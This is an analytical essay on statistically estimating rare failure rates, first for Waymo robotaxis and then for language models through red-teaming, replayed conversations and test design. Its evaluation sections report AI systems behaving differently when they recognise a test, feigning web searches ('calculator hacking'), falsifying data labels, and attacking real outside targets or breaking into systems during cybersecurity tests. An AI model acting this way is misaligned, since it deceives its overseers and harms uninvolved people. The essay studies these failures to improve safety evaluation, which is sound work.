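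The second was in Tempe on 14 September 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle then hit the rider and drove off. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and its driving system as engaged.

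Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The institute's data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers in its study areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

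The two observed are a third of the six expected, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The result is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold. The expected number is also uncertain. The chance would be 0.6% if a better-matched benchmark gave nine, and 24% if it gave four. Waymo's concentration in busy districts could raise the expected number, while its low speeds could lower it. Nearly half of its crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

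Other drivers seem to have caused both deaths. An analyst who leaves them out for that reason would also have to remove from the human figure the crashes in which someone else hit the driver. If those made up half of the six expected fatal crashes, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would cause three on average. It would cause none 5% of the time, so the result would still be borderline.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not establish how much the risk of death has changed either. By Waymo's definition, both fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones. For human drivers, the same benchmarks imply about six fatal crashes among 58 serious ones. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not support assuming that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

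Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND study, but that figure applies only if no one dies during the test. With two fatal crashes, RAND's benchmark would require about 578 million miles. That benchmark is also a poor match, because it counts deaths on all American roads, while the institute counts vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets.

Two fatal crashes would require only about 286 million miles against the institute's higher figure. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles between April and June, so it probably passed that mark during the summer. A third fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 352 million. In August, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison, but the conclusion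 is not yet secure, because one more crash could change it.

In January, Zipper (2026) took a sceptical view in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. We still don't know whether robotaxis reduce deaths, but two different methods now suggest a large reduction in injury crashes on city streets in Waymo's five areas.

### New cities, freeways, snow and other companies

Waymo's injury rate varied less between cities (0.52 to 0.86 per million miles) than the human benchmark did (1.95 to 6.71). Much of the variation in Waymo's percentage reductions therefore comes from differences in the benchmark. In a city where human drivers had only one injury crash per million miles, Waymo's average rate of 0.67 would be a 33% reduction, not 82%.

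A new city also provides little evidence of its own at first. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's results for its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it had no serious crashes and human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance 30% of the time. By June the expected number for human drivers had risen to 1.9, and the chance of such a fleet having none was still 15%. The reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta were already statistically significant, but confidence about serious crashes has to come mainly from other cities.

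Insurers typically combine the two kinds of evidence by taking a weighted average of a city's own record and the record elsewhere, giving the city's own record more weight as crashes accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. Each area's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of every estimate came from elsewhere. Giving more weight to cities with similar roads, pedestrian numbers and past crashes might improve the forecasts, but Jang calculated that Waymo would need to operate in about twelve cities before the improvement became detectable.

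The surface-street record does not cover freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (17 November 2026) reported that California had ordered Waymo off its freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo could have a low crash rate on city streets and still have a serious weakness around freeway roadworks, because the city miles include none.

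Waymo's crash data also include no driving in snow, because its five areas have no appreciable snowfall. The human benchmark has the same gap, and reweighting cannot fill it.

Waymo's record also doesn't apply to other companies. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person might have reported to the police, compared with Waymo's 64. Teoh and colleagues did not have Cruise's mileage, so they could not calculate which company had the lower crash rate. Waymo's own total combines many software versions. The fleet drove more than a third of its miles in the first half of 2026, so the average is weighted towards recent software, but it cannot reveal a new fault in the latest release.

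Crash rates miss some dangerous behaviour because it doesn't cause a crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists an open federal case in which a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. A car could do this many times before it hit a child, and the miles it drove until then would count as safe.

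## Can red-teaming or a beta test give a failure rate?

Before release, developers rarely have a random sample of a language model's future use, so they rely heavily on red-teaming and limited trials. One confirmed example from red-teaming shows that a failure exists, but not how often it will occur, because nobody knows how likely the testers' inputs are in real use.

Suppose testers write 1,000 prompts asking for help with poisons, and 50 of them get a dangerous answer. The 5% attack success rate describes only those prompts. To turn it into a failure rate in use, the testers would need to know what share of real messages resemble those prompts. They could also raise the 5% without changing the model, by dropping their weakest prompts.

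*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares failure rates that OpenAI measured on difficult prompts with those it measured in ordinary use. The difficult prompts come from real users and had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of those about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In ordinary ChatGPT use, violations involving violence were rarer than those involving sexual content, at 13.7 and 110.2 per 100,000 answers respectively. For extremism, the failure rate was 0.0% on the difficult prompts and 4.6 per 100,000 answers in ordinary use.

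A prompt set can even be misleading about whether a new model is safer. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in use.

The way testers choose prompts can also favour the newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1,000 prompts, all equally common in use, and they have 500 of those prompts in common. The models are equally safe, but on a test built from the old model's failures, the new one will fail only half as often. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than GPT-6 Astra because the prompts were written to defeat earlier models.

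The measured improvement also depends on the prompts. OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model. On attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming program, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. On 1,810 attacks chosen by the security company Gray Swan, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. The scoring differed, since Gray Swan gave the attacker 15 attempts at each scenario. OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so a larger improvement on GPT-Red's attacks is unsurprising.

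### Who gets into the sample

Contracted experts choose what to test based on their experience. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and used six environments. Experts can find failures that most users would not recognise, but they cannot represent everyone who will use the model, including teenagers, people in distress, and people writing in a language that none of the experts speaks.

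Open competitions and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, attract people with skill, time and an interest in the prize. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report each flaw, so they produce a list of flaws with no count of failed attempts. Ten reports could come from 20 attempts or 20 million. Bounties also miss people who would rather exploit or sell a flaw than report it.

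Programs can generate attack prompts by the hundred thousand, but the test misses any kind of request the program does not generate. In an early example cited by Reichherzer and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model reported that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. With about 170 flags, the 95% margin of error is only about 15% of that rate either way, but this margin is for the synthetic prompts and does not apply to the requests users would make.

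A fixed prompt set makes it easy to compare versions of a model, but it includes only the problems its writers knew about. It also becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI, for example, has dropped two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models pass nearly everything in them.

Some companies simulate the users instead. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations. A batch with no failures gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and only for customers like the simulated ones. Stand-ins replace any tool that could change an account, so the simulations don't test for delays, side effects or faults in the bank's own systems. Nubank uses the method to catch errors early and relies on live tests to decide what to deploy.

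A beta test has real users, so its inputs are closer to those in actual use. Jones and colleagues note that beta data correct only part of the mismatch, because use changes over time. A beta test is also small compared with later use. If 1,000 beta testers send 50 messages each without a failure, the upper bound is 60 failures per million messages. A failure rate at that bound would mean 150,000 failures a day across ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages.

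Those 50,000 messages also come from only 1,000 people. If 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a random group of 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including none of them. Beta testers choose to take part, as the drivers in public road trials do, so they are not a random group, and someone planning to misuse the model can wait for the release.

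### Forecasts from past conversations

A developer with a model already in use can draw a random sample from its real conversations. Williams and colleagues select a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. A language model acting as judge labels each answer. The share labelled as failures is their forecast of the new model's failure rate, and after release they use the same judge to measure the actual rate.

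They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For prohibited content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The method predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

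| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

The high correlation partly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well as the replay forecast, which was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but did not have a better average score. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer in 8.

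The forecasts that the researchers registered before GPT-5.4's release did not significantly beat either alternative. The published forecasts come from a version of the method that they improved after the release but before they looked at the outcomes.

The forecast was least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live service rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test setup had copied the live service perfectly.

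Replayed traffic still excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, developers' API traffic, and conversations with file attachments. People with something to hide may well prefer a temporary chat, so the sample could underrepresent the most dangerous requests. The replay also ends after one answer, so it misses users who respond to a refusal by rewording the request.

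Outside evaluators generally cannot get private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access in 2023 and 2024. Using it raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest increase given how old the conversations were and how participants were recruited.

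### What laboratories report

For Astra's system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then flagged severe misbehaviour, defined as actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

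The card also includes results from Apollo and from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network and counted the runs in which Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a separate count from AISI tests in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had real internet access. The intervals below are two-sided Clopper–Pearson, calculated from the counts.

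| Model and test | Failures | Runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, severe flags in replayed coding tasks | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043–0.088% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same tasks | 73 | 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.106–0.169% |
| Astra, falsified data labels (Apollo) | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10–0.27% |
| Astra, same task with the harm explained | 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 0–0.018% |
| Astra, attacks outside the challenge (AISI) | 60 | 499 | 12% | 9–15% |
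| Astra, same test with internet access clearly forbidden | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.05–1.4% |
| Mythos 5, unsanctioned actions with real internet access | 9 | 43 | 21% | 10–36% |

The intervals account for chance but not for the choice of task. Telling Astra plainly not to use the internet cut its observed rate of attacks by a factor of 30. In a later AISI test with 100 different scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 32% of runs. The observed rates therefore range from 0.4% to 32% for the same model and much the same kind of failure. None of them predicts the rate in ordinary use, where few people set such challenges.

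The comparison between Astra and Sol on the replayed tasks is more useful. Both models had the same tasks and judge, so many of the errors that would distort one model's rate also affect the other's. Astra's overall rate was 53% lower than Sol's, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%, although Astra searched for credentials more often. OpenAI warns that the result measures risk inside the company better than risk to outside customers.

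Even a complete count of failures needs a suitable denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, which gives a rate of about 8 incidents per billion transcripts. But such a break-in requires internet access, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of it. Counting only those gives about 430 per billion. Neither rate applies to customer use, because the tests ran without the safeguards in the released models.

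### Failures that nobody has found

A search can provide some information about what it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one method while breaking codes in the Second World War. Suppose the testers have n finds, which they sort into distinct failure forms, and f₁ of those forms have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be a new form is

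f₁/n.

To see why, suppose we remove one find at random. Its form will be missing from the rest only if that form turned up once, and the chance of picking such a find is f₁/n.

For example, a random sample of a million conversations might contain 200 failures in 40 forms, 18 of them seen only once. The chance that the next failure will be a new form is then about 18/200, or 9%. Since the overall failure rate is 200 per million, forms not yet seen cause about 18 failures per million conversations. The estimate would be the same whether these came from one form at 18 per million or 18,000 forms at one per billion each. If every form had turned up at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but there could still be unseen forms, just as a system can be unsafe even if a test finds no failures.

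Williams and colleagues used a different calculation to bound how common an undiscovered form could be. They assumed that their audit would detect any new form that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A form with a true rate of one in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of such samples. If there were up to ten new forms at least this common, the chance of missing one or more of them would be at most 5%. The audit found no new form in GPT-5.4's conversations, but a form slightly rarer than one in 35,000 could still occur about 70,000 times in a day's 2.5 billion messages. The evidence that the audit would detect new forms is also thin, because it comes from a retrospective test in which the audit detected calculator hacking, a fairly common failure.

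The overlap between two teams' finds can be used to estimate how many forms of failure exist. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose team A finds 30 forms and team B finds 24, of which 12 are the same. Team B found 12 of team A's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the forms that exist, the total is 24/0.4 = 60. The teams found 42 between them, so there are about 18 that neither team has found.

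This works only if the teams search independently and every form is equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 100 forms, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any of 30 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding any of 70 hard ones. Each team will find about 31, with about 20 in common, so the estimate will be 31 × 31/20, or 48. Together the teams will again know of about 42, but they will think that only six are missing when 58 are.

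Anthropic's search of its logs has a similar weakness. It found all four known incidents again, which suggests few others remain, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 6% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew about these four, so incidents that look different may be harder to catch.

Both methods are unreliable when testers adapt to what they find. A tester who finds a working attack tries variations on it, so forms that would have been seen once are seen many times, and the Good–Turing estimate is too low. In a bounty that rejects duplicates, every accepted form appears once, so the estimate is 100%. Two teams that read the same published jailbreaks will have more findings in common than independent teams would, so the capture-recapture total is too low. If the teams divide the work between them or the developer patches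 flaws between the two searches, the overlap shrinks and the total is too high.

Attackers keep adapting after release. If a developer blocks 99 of 100 known attacks, the failure rate on the old test set falls by 99%. But attackers can all switch to the one that still works, so the failure rate in actual use may hardly change.

A better measure for this situation is how long the model resists a persistent attacker. OpenAI tests Astra against programs that adapt their attacks to its answers, and counts a success only if the model withstands every attempt in a given budget. The score therefore falls as the budget grows, and it still depends on how skilled the test attackers are compared with real ones.

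### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test runs, then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of test runs but only 1% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate is 0.1% in testing and 0.99% in use, and running more tests will not reduce the difference.

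Models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own runs. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests, and wrongly classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test runs, depending on the test, GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Because it could identify far more tests than it mentioned, the lack of such a statement is weak evidence that it had not noticed a test.

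Replayed conversations reduce the problem. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures, the rate in replayed ChatGPT conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. Replayed coding tasks are harder to disguise because a model has to imitate the tools. Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra's advantage over Sol in severe flags rose from 53% to 57%. Recognition is therefore a less likely explanation for the improvement, though the exclusion cannot remove tasks in which a model was suspicious but didn't say so.

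In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced suspicion in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

AISI faced the same uncertainty after one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports follow-up tests of eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack on an outside target in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The researchers could not determine whether the lower attack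 rate reflected better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

A test can also overestimate the risk when a model recognizes it as a test, because the model may then take harmful actions that it would avoid if the victims were real. In the same scenarios, Astra's reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than its rate in a real network.

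However, testers cannot safely dismiss such attacks. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real people. When the researchers recreated the incident in simulation, the model often continued the attack even in situations where, if asked directly, it said this would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the test is simulated.

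## How should a limited test budget be divided?

A tester with a budget of 10,000 rollouts could run 10,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts 100 times each. If the prompts are a random sample of the conditions of use, both tests give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but the first is usually much more precise.

### Many prompts or many runs

Suppose the tester draws m prompts and runs each one k times. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

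variance = σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mk).

The between-prompt variance, σ_b², measures how much the elicitation probability differs from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², measures how much outcomes vary across repeated runs of the same prompt. Running the same prompts more often reduces only the within-prompt contribution to the estimate's variance, while adding new prompts reduces both contributions.

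The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With k runs per prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what the same number of independent trials would give. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the actual sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size (Kalton, Brick and Lê, *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*).

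For 100 prompts run 100 times each, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 10,000 rollouts therefore estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 198 independent trials would. More runs on the same 100 prompts could not raise that number above 200.

| How the tester spends 10,000 rollouts | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, 1 run each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
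| 1,000 prompts, 10 runs each | 9,174 | 1,818 | 1,099 |
| 100 prompts, 100 runs each | 5,025 | 198 | 111 |
| 10 prompts, 1,000 runs each | 910 | 20 | 11 |

For rare failures, ρ is close to the chance that a prompt that failed once will fail again when rerun. It is 0 if every prompt is equally likely to fail, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. A tester can therefore estimate ρ by running many prompts once and then rerunning the ones that failed.

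Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem, and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. These failures were common, and the models ran with fairly low randomness, so ρ could be quite different for rare harmful answers.

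One run per prompt is best when new prompts cost nothing. If each new prompt costs c_p and each run costs c_r, the best number of runs per prompt is

k = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (c_p/c_r)].

If ρ = 0.5 and a prompt costs as much as 100 runs, perhaps because an expert has to write it, the best number of runs per prompt is 10. Zhou and colleagues also recommend two or three runs per prompt in a pilot test, because single runs cannot separate the variance between prompts from the variance between runs of the same prompt.

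Better allocation can greatly reduce the number of model calls needed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that moving calls from repeats to new questions and alternative wordings roughly halved the measurement error on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) chose how to divide 1,100 outputs between new coding tasks and repeats. Their intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling, which would need about twice as many outputs to match them.

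A test with no failures is harder to interpret, because it contains no information about ρ. Suppose 100 prompts are each run 100 times with no failures. Treating the 10,000 rollouts as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. If every bad prompt fails half the time, ρ is about 0.5 and the bound is 1.5%. But if the elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is about 0.6%. Because the same ρ can give different bounds, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial formula. A tester who knows nothing about ρ can count each prompt as one trial, which gives a bound of 3% that holds in all these cases.

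### What single runs miss

Testing whether a persistent user can get a harmful answer requires running the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with ordinary randomness.

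| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's 1.6% is the share of requests that succeed when someone asks once and gets the model's most likely answer. The 74.0% is the share that succeed at least once when someone asks the same thing 10,000 times. Neither is the average failure rate per answer on these requests. If every request had the same elicitation probability, a rate of only 0.013% per answer would produce the 74.0%.

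Counting a request as a failure if the judge flags any of its 10,000 answers also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 63% of requests. Olmo appeared to fail on 17.9%, which suggests that the judge makes such mistakes less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

Reports can confuse rates per prompt with rates per answer. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five answers to each. Four prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), led to an answer that the evaluation rated more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive answers, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. If a prompt counted whenever any of its five answers was harmful, the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

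Some uses require a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four runs, the same five averaged 86%.

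The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single runs right, and got all 16 runs right in 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, the family score would have been only 70%. It was higher because the errors were concentrated in a few prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six of its recorded runs, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. More runs per prompt help to measure the occasional failures, but finding the consistent ones takes more prompts.

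Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so these scores do not measure failure rates in ordinary use.

### Prompts and cars that fail together

Different prompts can also be near-copies of one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems that a program generated from templates by changing names and numbers. The standard deviation of a 100-problem test's score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

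The same formula applies, with the template in place of the prompt. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9, so its roughly 5,000 questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones. Related prompts can be less redundant than this. In Kelly and colleagues' prompt families, ρ was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models, so four related prompts gave about as much information as three independent ones.

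Failures on a template can also be concentrated in a single value. Kim and colleagues traced about 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures on one template to problems in which a certain fraction was 2/7. A test with dozens of versions of that problem could miss most of the risk if none of them used 2/7.

Cars that run the same software can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a company has driven ten software versions for a million miles each. Each version had a 10% chance of containing a fault that causes five crashes per million miles, and versions without the fault never crash. The average rate is 0.5 crashes per million miles, so the company should expect five crashes in 10 million miles.

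If the crashes were independent, the chance of none would be 0.7%. The actual chance is 35%, which is the chance that all ten versions are free of the fault. Doubling the number of cars would double the mileage but leave the chance at 35%. To learn more about how often new versions have the fault, the company would have to test more versions.

More miles help if the company wants to know only about its current version. A million miles would reveal the fault, if present, more than 99% of the time. Similarly, differences between prompts add no uncertainty if the tester cares only about the prompts in the test, for example when checking that an update has not broken a fixed set of tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' data, an interval that treated all runs as independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the problems already tested.

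An analyst can allow for clustering by resampling whole templates, versions or weeks instead of single results, but this works poorly when there are few of them. In Qiu's tests with 40 coding tasks from a single software project, the resampled intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier results and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. For scores based on single attempts, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time in the clustered designs. A car company could use the differences between its earlier software versions in the same way, if it believed new versions would vary about as much.

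### Testing risky cases more heavily

A tester who knows which prompts are risky can sample more of them. Suppose 1% of a model's use is risky, with a failure rate of 5%, and the other 99% has a failure rate of 0.01%. The overall rate is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.0599%.

With 10,000 prompts drawn at random, only about 100 would be risky, and the relative error would be 41%.

Suppose a stratified sample has n_h prompts from each group, or stratum. If W_h is the group's share of use and S_h is the standard deviation of outcomes within it, the variance of the weighted estimate is

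variance = Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h.

Neyman (1934) showed that, for a fixed total number of tests, the variance of the estimated overall failure rate is smallest when n_h, the number of tests in group h, is proportional to W_h × S_h. Here W_h is the group's share of use and S_h is the standard deviation of its test outcomes, with each test scored as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For rare failures, S_h is close to the square root of the group's failure rate. A group with 100 times the failure rate of another therefore needs about 10 times as many tests relative to its share of use.

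In the example, Neyman's rule assigns 1,804 prompts to the risky group and 8,196 to the rest. The variance falls by 76%, and the relative error falls from 41% to 20%. Random sampling would need about 41,000 prompts to reach the same precision.

The test would produce about 91 failures in 10,000 prompts, a raw rate of 0.91%, which is 15 times the true rate. To correct for this, the tester weights each group's failure rate by its share of use, as in the Tesla calculation. The weighted estimate is right on average for any division of the prompts, as long as the shares are correct and every group is tested. If the risky group were really 2% of use, the estimate would be a little over half the true rate.

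A poor division can give a less precise estimate than simple random sampling. If the tester put 9,000 prompts in the risky group and 1,000 in the ordinary group, the variance would be 65% higher. The ordinary group would usually have no failures in the test, even though it accounts for a sixth of the failures in use. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can do worse than sampling each group in proportion to its size, and he recommended proportional sampling when researchers do not know enough to adjust. Proportional sampling is safe, but here it would cut the variance by only 4% compared with simple random sampling.

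Oversampling also reduces the precision of the overall estimate if the groups turn out to be alike. In an example from Kalton and colleagues, a survey takes 1,000 households from a region with 80% of the population and 1,000 from a region with 20%. If the two regions have the same average and spread, the 2,000 households give a national estimate only as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,471.

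### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Collecting more outputs does not help much if the judge mislabels them. Suppose again that the true failure rate is 0.01% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs, but that it catches only 90% of failures. In a million outputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 good outputs, so about 92% of its 1,090 flags would be false.

If f is the share of outputs flagged, s is the share of failures that the judge catches and e is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, the corrected rate is

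p = (f − e)/(s − e).

In this example, that is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.01%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

The tester has to estimate s and e from outputs that people have labelled. If people have labelled m₁ failures and m₀ good outputs, and the judge has labelled n test outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

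[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × e(1 − e)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − e)².

For common outcomes, the method can work with few human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. For rare failures, the middle term can make the method useless. If the tester in the example thought that e was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 0.021%, about twice the true rate. With e at 0.11%, it would be slightly below zero.

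To estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 50%, people would have to label about 500,000 good outputs to measure e, the judge's false-flag rate, precisely enough. Without a judge, they could reach the same precision by labelling 40,000 random outputs and finding about four failures. Correcting for the judge's errors therefore saves labour only if its false flags are much rarer, or if its error rates are already known from other work.

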